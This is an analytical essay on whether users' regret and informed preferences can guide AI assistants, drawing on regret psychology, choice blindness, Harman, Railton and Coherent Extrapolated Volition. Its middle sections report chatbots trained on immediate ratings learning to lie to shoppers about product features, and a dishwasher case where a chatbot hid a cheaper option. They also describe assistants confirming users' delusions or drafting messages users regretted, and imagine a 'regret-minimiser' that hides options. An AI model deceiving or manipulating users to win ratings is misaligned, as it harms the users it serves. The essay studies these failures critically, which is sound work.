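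Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their failures to act more in the long run. In a telephone survey of 60 adults, 75 per cent said they regretted the things they had not done more than the things they had. This could have been because they had more regrets of that kind, so the researchers asked another 30 adults to compare their biggest regret of each kind, and 70 per cent chose the failure to act. In interviews and questionnaires, 77 people described 213 regrets. Of those within the person's control, 63 per cent were failures to act. Eleven regrets were about an interest the person had never pursued, but nobody regretted time spent on a hobby, even one they had since given up.

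The most direct test involved 32 people at places such as bus stops and laundry rooms. When they thought about the past week, 53 per cent most regretted something they had done, but 84 per cent most regretted a failure to act when they thought about their whole lives.

Later results are weaker. Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the original designs in 2022. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its entry on *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, reports that they found the pattern in three designs, with smaller effects, but not in the one that had used people's own recent and lifelong regrets. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, then tried that design on 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Of those asked about the last few days, 58 per cent regretted an action more, compared with 51 per cent of those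 asked about their whole lives. This small shift was in the predicted direction, but actions remained the more common regret in both groups. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors were young and had little past to look back on, which they admit is speculation. It seems fairly safe to say that regrets about actions become somewhat less prominent with time, but the 84 per cent figure is unreliable because it came from a sample of 32.

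Even a small shift matters to a system that learns from regret, because several of the likely causes have nothing to do with how good the choice was. Gilovich and Medvec point out that people repair their mistaken actions or find something good in them. The harm from an action is limited to what happened, while the imagined benefits of a missed opportunity can keep growing. The fears that held someone back also fade. For example, Cornell students expected an extra course to disrupt their lives more than graduates thought it would have disrupted theirs. Someone who turned down a risky job may therefore regret it more each year without learning anything new about the job.

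The regrets people call their biggest are not necessarily the most painful. Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. In three studies reported in *Varieties of regret* (1998), he, Gilovich and Medvec found that regrets about actions tended to involve "hot" emotions, while those about inaction could be wistful or despairing. A system that counts regrets without recording the emotions involved would miss this difference.

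### Regret that people predict

An assistant has to place an order before it can learn whether Alice regrets the burger, so it might instead ask whether she *expects* to regret it. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found that people predict this badly. Subway riders expected to feel much worse about missing a train narrowly than about missing it by a wide margin, but those who had narrowly missed one reported no more regret than the others. Players in a contest to rank household products by price made the same mistake. Gilbert and colleagues think people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

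Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, noticed that the losers in that contest had received a consolation prize, which may have reduced their regret. They ran a similar contest with 92 students and no consolation prize. On a 225-millimetre line, students who lost narrowly marked their regret at 145 on average, while students who only imagined a narrow loss marked it at 104. The narrow losers were also more cautious in a card game afterwards, where 78 per cent of them declined to risk their winnings on another card, compared with 33 per cent of those who had imagined losing.

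These figures exclude 12 of the 30 narrow losers, who had not believed everything the experimenters told them. Those 12 averaged only 95. Including them would lower the group's average to about 125. It would also cut the gap roughly in half, if the four sceptics excluded from the comparison group resembled the rest of that group. The result is suggestive, but too fragile to overturn the earlier one. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007) found that people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation but slightly underpredicted it over course marks. An assistant therefore cannot correct for the error by discounting every prediction by the same amount.

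If people are good at avoiding self-blame, a lack of regret is also weaker evidence that they chose well. *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts* (2025) studied people whose finances had gone badly wrong. Even among those who thought their own financial decisions had contributed, fewer than half of the regrets concerned spending, and many people expressed no regret about their bad financial decisions. Some may still think what they bought was worth it, but a system that treated their lack of regret as approval would help them borrow again.

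### Defending a choice one did not make

People may not complain when they get something they turned down. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, named this effect *choice blindness*. According to NEJM Clinician, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. Six times, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but three of those times the experimenter had secretly swapped in the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

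The usual interpretation is that people have poor access to their own reasons and invent them afterwards. If so, someone could sincerely explain why she is happy with an outcome she rejected a minute earlier. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments come to like the swapped option more. This change may not always last. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered some of the ratings that 88 people had given to faces. The participants missed nearly 41 per cent of the alterations, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3 per cent of the time.

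Recent work suggests that people may not be blind to swapped choices at all. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at once. After learning of the trick, they picked out 84 per cent of the swapped pairs, and counting both kinds of report they caught 92 per cent. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment later identified, on average, nearly seven of their eight swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

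Participants who picked out a swap afterwards may not have noticed it at the time, since they could look at the pair again and work out which picture they would have chosen. But their pupils also widened more at swapped pictures, including ones they did not mention, so it is likely that they often noticed and kept quiet. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest in 2005 that interviews with his participants ruled out a fear of speaking up. He and Grassi and colleagues may both be right about their own experiments, because Johansson used sleight of hand with real photographs, while Grassi and colleagues used a computer, which people readily suspect of making errors.

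Who is right makes little difference to a system that learns from regret, because people who do not notice that they got the wrong thing will not regret it, and people who notice but assume it was supposed to happen will not report it. Users of an assistant have even more reason than experimental subjects to assume that an odd result was intended.

A complaint can be mistaken, just as a failure to complain can. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected it with great confidence, and this changed their later preferences.

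### Being glad of a worse choice

In the cases so far, people without regrets had missed something, excused themselves or kept quiet. Harman argues that someone can understand her situation perfectly, reasonably feel glad about her choice, and still have chosen the worse option.

Harman starts from a kind of reasoning that usually works. One evening she could work on a paper or see a film. She knows that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has the baby, she will love him and be glad she had him. Her gladness will be reasonable, and she will not have been misled about anything. By the same reasoning she should have the baby now, but almost everyone thinks she should wait.

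The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. If someone reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will not be in a worse position to judge by then, she should prefer it now. Philosophers have defended a similar principle for beliefs, on the grounds that a well-informed future self is a kind of expert. But beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same for a given question, while what it is reasonable to prefer can change because people come to love someone. The young mother can reasonably not wish that she had waited, even if she admits that her life would have gone much better, because then this child would not exist.

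The girl will be glad whichever choice she makes, since if she waits she will love a later child just as much. Her two predictions support opposite choices, which is enough to show that the reasoning sometimes fails. But people who expect to be happy either way usually conclude that either choice is fine, and this girl could choose wrongly. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't reliably identify the better one either. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who is barely managing. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, yet she would be more intensely glad of that child than she would ever be of a prudent decision not to have one, because people feel more strongly about someone they love than about having been prudent.

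In Harman's other main example, which is more disputed, parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They later love the adult their child has become and would not want him to be different. Harman thinks this preference is reasonable, but also that the child would have been better off with the implant. Many deaf people reject the second claim. Her case against the principle does not depend on that claim, because her example of the fourteen-year-old is enough on its own.

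She still thinks later gladness is a good reason to think a choice was right when the merits of the choice explain the gladness, as they do with the paper. It is a bad reason when the gladness comes from misleading evidence, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The same must hold for a lack of regret. Suppose an assistant persuades a man with a small flat and long working hours to get a dog, and a year later he says he would never give her up. He is sincere, but he would probably say the same if getting a dog had been a foolish decision, so his lack of regret gives little reason to recommend dogs to people like him.

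Pooling many people's reports would not remove the bias from attachment, because it shifts them all in the same direction. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses this as an objection to relying on what parents say about parenthood.

Harman leaves open whether regret can mislead in the reverse way, so that someone reasonably regrets the better choice. A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which she uses for a different purpose, seems to be an example. A patient can have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday, and on Thursday she books Sunday. On Sunday morning, before the operation, she wishes she had booked Saturday, because then it would be over. She has learned nothing new, and her decision was right. An assistant that asked her that morning which day she preferred would learn to book the more painful operation.

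### A system that serves only regret

Some people regret nearly everything. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a "hyperregret disorder" in which a person regrets every choice, so their regret carries no information about their preferences. The extreme case is probably rare. In milder cases, an assistant could compare each regret with the person's usual level of regret, much as Chen and colleagues compared each of a person's priorities with that person's average. This works unless the person regrets everything equally.

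A more common limitation is that people regret a choice only if they can imagine having done better, and they may imagine the alternative wrongly or not at all. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* describes regret as an emotion based on comparison, unlike anger or sadness, which even a newborn can feel. A woman who never hears about a cheaper mortgage will not regret the one she has, even if it costs her thousands more. Someone can also be tormented by having passed up a career that would have made him miserable.

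Using regret as evidence becomes dangerous if a system treats low regret as its goal. Armstrong warns in passing that we may create a "regret-minimiser" unless we balance the regret assumption with others. The psychology of regret suggests ways such a system could lower regret without giving people more of what they wanted. It could hide the cheaper mortgage, or soothe Alice until she no longer minds the burgers. It could encourage attachments that people would later refuse to wish away. It could also make decisions on people's behalf, since only 10 of the 213 regrets that Gilovich and Medvec collected concerned events beyond the person's control.

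One of Armstrong's partial replies is to ask people questions about regret, such as whether the regret they or someone else expressed in a given situation was likely to be genuine. If we assume that the answers are correct, we get a more detailed rule about when regret counts without writing it ourselves. Most people would agree, for example, that thanking a formal aunt proves little and that complaining to a close friend proves more. But the answers are also statements, and the choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt people's explanations of their own reactions.

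His other suggestion is to look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, which would at least help distinguish it from regret expressed out of politeness. From pupil size alone, Grassi and colleagues could tell swapped pictures from unswapped ones 65.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. But wide pupils indicate surprise or arousal, not specifically regret. Even a perfect detector of regret would give the same reading for the man who skipped the inspection and the man whose car was under the tree.

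Armstrong recommends balancing regret against other evidence, which would reduce what a regret-minimiser gains from some of its tricks. For example, a system gains less by hiding the mortgage if it also gives weight to what people choose when they know all the options. But someone has to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, and using people's regrets to decide would already assume a weight for regret.

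## What users' later regret detects and what it misses

Developers who train a model on people's ratings commonly ask for them straight after a conversation, before anyone has had a chance to regret anything. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this timing alone can teach a model to mislead people, and they tested a way of letting raters see an outcome before rating.

### Why early ratings reward high hopes

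Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. There is a 30 per cent chance that the cheapest set has it, and the shop's chatbot has this information. In this invented example, a set with 8K is worth 1 to her, a set without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Value she expects as she leaves | Average value once she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
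| There is a 30 per cent chance | Leaves without buying | 0 | 0 |
| It definitely has 8K | Buys the set | 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

Training on the shopper's rating favours lying if she rates the chatbot as she leaves, because her rating then reflects what she hopes the television will be like. It favours honesty if she rates the chatbot after trying the television. Liang and colleagues call what she rates as she leaves foresight value, and what she rates after trying the television hindsight value. Both are averages over possible outcomes, but foresight value uses the shopper's own probabilities, which the chatbot has just had a chance to influence.

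Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome of a purchase, because waiting for real people to buy the wrong television would be slow and some of them would lose money. After the conversation and the purchase, a second model, the world model, generates a plausible result, and the rater sees it before giving a judgement. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the chatbot gains nothing by overpraising the television.

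Liang and colleagues add that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. This is right, but the chatbot could still learn to exploit an error it didn't cause. If the world model wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60 per cent, for example, the lie would earn an average of 0.2 and training would favour it again.

They also prove a bound on how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two courses of action is limited:

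```
error  ≤  γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)
```

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 9 when N is zero to about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. A television's resolution is obvious within minutes, but judging advice to change careers would need a much longer simulation, in which the world model would have far more chances to make mistakes.

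### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots with language models playing the customer and the judge. The chatbots were versions of Llama with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In each scenario, the chatbot could see features of three products that the customer could not see. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature got −1. A customer who bought a suitable product got the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

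In one of these simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Since no other outcome scores below zero, at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. When the chatbot was trained with simulated hindsight instead, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but average utility rose to 0.18.

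The researchers then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price. The chatbot gave pre-generated replies. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

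| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The differences in the other three rows are large, and Liang and colleagues report that each would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But their tests compare individual participants, and all 200 read prepared replies from the same ten scenarios, so the results are stronger evidence about those scenarios than about chatbots in general.

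The experiment is a good test of one kind of regret, disappointment about a fact. Participants shopped in an imaginary shop for something the researchers had told them to want, and "regret" meant returning it. Because the requirement stayed the same, a chatbot could not gain by persuading them that they had never needed 8K. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable television would not have found out.

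Liang and colleagues also describe a case in which the hindsight-trained chatbot misled a simulated customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. It told him that only the $950 model had adjustable racks, although a $770 model did too. He bought the $950 model and its racks did adjust, so he had nothing to complain about, like the woman who never hears about a cheaper mortgage. This chatbot had learned from "partial hindsight", in which the judge finds out only about the product the customer bought. In other runs the judge had full information, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher.

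Another possible weakness is that the training feedback came from a language model. Liang and colleagues checked this feedback by asking 30 people to compare two shops' chatbots in each of ten training scenarios, and in all ten the majority agreed with the simulated judge. This is reassuring for shopping, where it is fairly easy to tell whether a customer is satisfied, but it is little evidence that a model can predict how someone will feel about a divorce.

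### Three distortions in real conversations

Real users bring their own goals to a conversation, and the conversation may change them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from language models' classifications of the conversations and summaries of common patterns.

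They say that a conversation disempowers someone if it distorts their beliefs, their value judgements or their actions. They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- *Reality distortion* makes her beliefs less accurate. She comes to think the site is poor scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- *Value-judgement distortion* makes her judgements less true to her own values. She knows about the species, but the assistant pressures her into thinking that economic needs should come first.
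- *Action distortion* makes her actions fit her values less well. She wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and submits a comment drafted by the assistant that fails to say so.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each distortion. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the assistant confirms a doubtful belief or the user hands over a personal decision. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value-judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. This potential does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have a similar power over their patients, and most patients are better off for seeing one.

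They call a distortion *actualised* if the conversation contains evidence that it happened. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and actualised action distortion in 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600). They found no actualised value-judgement distortion.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because they looked at single conversations and a person who regrets something a week later may never tell the assistant. That is plausible, but false alarms could also inflate the figures. The 0.018 per cent is about 270 conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000 would have produced 150 of them. The classifiers for potential agreed with human labels to within one level more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

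### Who was sorry

One summary of actualised action distortion covers about 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying that the words had not sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Another summary, of actualised reality distortion, describes people who became convinced, for instance, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and some lost money. Most continued to express these beliefs and did not express regret.

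The study's definitions partly explain why people appear to regret what an assistant leads them to do more often than what it leads them to believe. A conversation counted as actualised action distortion only if it showed that the person acted because of the assistant and that they either regretted or resented the action, or recognised that it was not really theirs. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was delighted with the reply did not count, so we cannot learn from the study how often people regret sending such messages.

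The researchers did not require regret for reality distortion. A person could qualify by stating a strengthened false belief, acting on one, or regretting having believed it. Regret was uncommon in these cases even though it counted. This is the more informative half of the contrast, although a conversation may have ended before the person had time to discover the mistake.

### What users rated highly

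Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had clicked a thumb up or down. About 80 per cent of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those with actualised reality distortion. It was much lower for conversations with actualised action or value-judgement distortion.

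The last of these results looks odd because the researchers found no actualised value-judgement distortion in 1.5 million conversations. The explanation is probably that the ratings come from a different set of conversations. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, for good or bad reasons. In August 2025, actualised reality distortion appeared in about 1 per cent of rated conversations, some 20 times its share of the December sample. Value-judgement distortion could likewise be more common among rated conversations. There are probably still few cases, so their average rating deserves little weight. The definition also required the person to regret or disown the value they had adopted, which makes a low rating almost inevitable. The same applies to the low ratings for action distortion.

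The high ratings for conversations with *potential* for harm are more interesting, because they do not follow from the definitions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, though they also allow that people may have a lasting desire to defer. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

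Timing may also explain some of the result. The share of positive ratings rose from 76 per cent in October 2024 to 84 per cent a year later, and conversations with potential for harm became more common over the same period. More of these conversations therefore come from months when users were giving higher ratings to everything, which makes their ratings look better against the average for the whole period. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so a change in what people talk about is a less likely explanation.

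Some of the flagged conversations may also have been good ones. In a related experiment, the researchers wrote prompts that invited a model to take over a user's judgement. In one, a tired user with a report due that afternoon has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to decide what to do. One answer tells the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grader classed the first answer as disempowering, but a preference model (another name for the reward model in RLHF) gave it the higher score. Many people in that situation would also prefer the first answer, and it is hard to see what they would later regret.

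That experiment also gives some reason to doubt that training must make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 such prompts and scored them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets barely changed the share that the grader classified as disempowering. The model's scores did not penalise these answers, but they did not favour them as strongly as users' ratings might suggest.

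### Mistakes a person can discover

Regret works well in the shopping experiment because the shopper knows what she wanted and learns the facts when the television arrives. It can also work for a message to a former partner. The sender sees the reply and still knows how she normally talks to him, so she can recognise that the assistant's words were not hers.

A man who believes he is under surveillance may not regret the conversations that confirmed it. The summaries describe users who treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy and took each confirmation from the assistant as further evidence. If such a man rates the assistant a month later, he will judge it by the belief it helped to strengthen, and he may well thank it. Delayed ratings from him would train the assistant to confirm more such beliefs. A model might even learn which users respond this way.

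The theory behind hindsight simulation has a corresponding gap, because in Liang and colleagues' equations the conversation can change a person's beliefs but not the preferences used to score the outcome. Suppose an assistant persuades a woman that compromise is weakness, and she leaves her husband. An accurate simulation of her life a year later might please her because she now admires people who refuse to compromise. Hindsight would correct a false forecast about that life, but it would not show whether she should judge it by her old values or her new ones. The case of Harman's young mother raises a similar difficulty, even though nobody has misled her.

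An outsider could do the rating instead. If they saw an accurate simulation of the man's month, in which nobody was following him, they would give a low rating to an assistant that had confirmed his fears. This would probably help with delusions about matters of fact, but the correction would come from the outsider's judgement, not the man's own regret. In the woman's case, the outsider would have no missing fact to supply and could offer only an opinion about marriage.

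People with false beliefs may also come to doubt them, especially if acting on them has bad consequences. Sharma and colleagues could not observe this because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. A study that followed users for a year might find a good deal of regret that theirs missed. For now, "most did not regret it" means only that most users did not express regret before the conversation ended.

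### Asking later

Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that accounts for long-term outcomes and on assistants that periodically check in with users, but they did not test either idea. Unlike simulation, real delayed feedback would not require a model that could predict the user's life. It would also be less complete. Users who stopped using the assistant in anger would be hard to reach, and someone who had consulted it forty times about a relationship could not easily say which conversation had caused the harm.

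More specific questions would help with some of this. Asking "Did you send the message, and would you send it again?" should reveal more than asking again for a score out of five. A developer could also compare early and late ratings, since a fall like the one from 3.74 to 2.65 is a strong sign that people left with false hopes. A rating that stays high is harder to interpret. The hindsight-trained chatbot's rating held steady because most of its customers got what they needed, but a man whose assistant had convinced him he was being followed could also keep rating it highly.

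## What a person would want if better informed

Showing the shopper whether her television has 8K before she rates the chatbot corrects one false belief. Some economists and philosophers go further and hold that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. On this view, what is good for Alice still depends on her own desires, but not on desires that rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning.

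### Four versions

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi had earlier called these "true" preferences and also required that the person be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. If Ron knew that B would do nothing for him and that medicine A was the best treatment, he would ask for A, so A is his informed preference.

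The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests each desire separately by asking whether it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him might lose his fear this way. Brandt requires only the knowledge available at the time, whereas the philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines the person having complete knowledge.

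Railton imagines a version of a person A, called A+, who reasons without error and knows everything about A and his circumstances. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. This may differ from what A+ wants for himself, because the two may have different needs. For example, A might need more information, but A+ already has it all. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

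*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea to a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky then asks what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused one of 60 per cent.

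### The argument and its premises

These proposals share an argument:

1. Many of a person's actual desires rest on false beliefs, ignorance or bad reasoning.
2. Correcting these errors leaves the person's own standpoint intact.
3. What a person would want from their own standpoint, without such errors, is what is good for them.

It follows that a person's corrected desires determine what is good for them.

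Ron, Lonnie and Fred all make factual mistakes, and real people often make similar ones. But many of the choices that worry people don't depend on such mistakes. Alice already knows what is in a burger. Harsanyi considers a drug addict who knows that his habit may ruin his health and his family life, but also that he enjoys the euphoria and would hate the withdrawal. If the addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, Harsanyi counts this as his informed preference, even if he seldom has the will power to act on it. If the addict concludes just as carefully that he should continue, Harsanyi accepts that too. This is consistent, but it ranks the addict's careful judgment above his cravings, and no fact about the drug justifies that ranking.

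Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive desire to wash one's hands very often, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Most people would agree to exclude the hand-washer's preference. But he may already know everything about germs, so excluding it requires a view about which desires are really his, as well as information.

Correction can change a person's standpoint if there is enough to correct. Ron still wants to get well after he learns about the medicines, and changes only how he goes about it. In a harder case from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating anyone. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be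 horrified by it. This correction changes Fred's emotions as well as his beliefs. Yudkowsky can still defend it by appealing to Fred's own ideals, but could not if Fred were proud of his hatred.

Facts can also change a desire without correcting it. A woman who vividly pictures her stomach digesting her dinner may lose her appetite, but her hunger wasn't a mistake. Any method that relies on vividness has to distinguish this effect from the one that cures the fear of dogs.

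Finally, Sen's objection from commitment still applies when a person is fully informed. The woman who refuses clothes made by forced labour may gain nothing by it, but an advisor who shared her principles would still want her to refuse them. A defender can reply that only desires about her own life count towards her welfare. This seems right but is hard to apply, because a desire such as a mother's wish for her son to do well is about both his life and hers.

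### Comparing lives from the inside

The argument is convincing about medicines and boxes, but much less so about choices between whole lives. In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati criticised the kind of account that, in Norlin's (1995) summary, requires a person to fully comprehend the various ways her life might go, in imagination as well as intellectually. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such an approach is unworkable.

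To see the difficulty, suppose a young woman could stay in a remote fishing village or become a surgeon in a city. Her advisor has to know what each life would be like for her, and could try to find out in several ways:

- The advisor could read descriptions of both lives. These might be accurate and still leave out what it is like to live them.
- She could live one life and then the other. But after years as a surgeon, she could not experience the village as someone who had never left it. If she started with the village, her memories of it would change her experience of the city.
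- She could forget each life before starting the next, and remember both at the end. Each experience would then be intact, but she would have to compare them with a single set of tastes, and her memories of the operating theatre might make the village seem dull.

Railton gives his advisor unlimited powers of imagination, which removes the practical obstacle but does not show that one mind could appreciate both lives without favouring one of them. A better reply is that many comparisons don't require this. We can know which medicine Ron should take for pneumonia without experiencing the illness under each treatment. The theory can therefore rank some options and leave others unranked, though people would probably most want help with the unranked ones.

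Rosati also doubts that the advisor's judgement has authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu (1997, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*), Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people's ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that such an account can count people's ideals among their motivations. This helps with Fred, whose ideals oppose his hatred, but it helps less when becoming fully informed would change the ideals themselves.

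### Two orders of learning

The advisor's answer may also depend on the order in which she learns things, because vivid information may change how much she cares about something. Her beliefs alone would not cause this if she updates them by the rules of probability, since the same evidence then leads to the same conclusion in any order.

Suppose Nadia has to choose between a job abroad and one near her parents. She cares about adventure and family, with weights that start at 0.5 each and always add up to 1. The job abroad scores 8 for adventure and 2 for family, and the job near her parents scores the reverse. She receives two vivid and accurate accounts. One describes life abroad and moves her weight on adventure halfway to 1. The other describes her parents' old age and does the same for her weight on family.

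If she hears about life abroad first, her weight on adventure rises to 0.75 and her weight on family falls to 0.25. The account of her parents then raises her weight on family to 0.625, halfway from 0.25 to 1. In the other order, adventure ends up with the larger weight.

| What Nadia has learned | Weight on adventure | Weight on family | Value of the job abroad | Value of the job at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
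| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Life abroad, then her parents' old age | 0.375 | 0.625 | 4.25 | 5.75 |
| Her parents' old age, then life abroad | 0.625 | 0.375 | 5.75 | 4.25 |

Nadia has the same information in the last two rows but wants opposite things. If she keeps alternating between the two accounts, the weight on whichever she heard last settles at about two thirds, so she changes her mind each time.

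A defender could say that giving extra weight to the latest account is itself an error, which an ideal advisor would not make. That is plausible here, but to correct the error someone has to decide how much weight each account deserves, which the procedure was meant to determine. Another reply is to accept only the conclusions that hold whatever order Nadia learns the accounts in, much as Bernheim and Rangel do with choices made in different settings. Neither job would then be better for her, which is a reasonable answer but gives her little help in choosing.

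Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*. When there is too much spread, he wants the AI to leave the matter open and consult a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Nobody knows how often learning works as it does for Nadia. In the study of question order, people's reports of their values changed with the order of the questions. This is mild evidence that order can matter, but the participants did not have full information.

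### An advisor too unlike the person

Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and he might abandon many of his people's beliefs in the process. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the resulting person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If an idealised hunter-gatherer came to have the scientist's interests, it is not obvious why those interests should determine what is good for the original man.

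Railton answers that the advisor has to consider what he would want if he were in the actual person's position. An advisor who loves mathematics could still want Fred to hunt well. But Railton admits that the advisor may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside completely. He compares this to a measurement problem, because giving someone the information needed to discover his interests may change what we want to measure. He thinks this calls for caution rather than scepticism. That seems fair for Lonnie, but an advisor who has known far richer lives might think so little of Fred's life that his advice would be useless.

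Yudkowsky proposes trusting extrapolated wishes less the harder they would be to explain to the actual person, and less as reasons to promote something than as reasons to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. This makes sense when prevention is only a small burden, but it would be harder to accept if it meant preventing someone's marriage because a future self objected for reasons the person couldn't understand.

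The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes choices for which people cannot get the information they need beforehand. Some experiences, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit, teach a person something she could not learn any other way. Some also change what she cares about most. Paul argues that having a first child typically does both, so a childless woman cannot work out how much she would value being a mother.

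An imaginary advisor does not obviously escape this problem. If she knows what motherhood is like from the inside, she has probably acquired a mother's attachments and so does not share the childless woman's standpoint. If she has not acquired them, she lacks some of a mother's knowledge.

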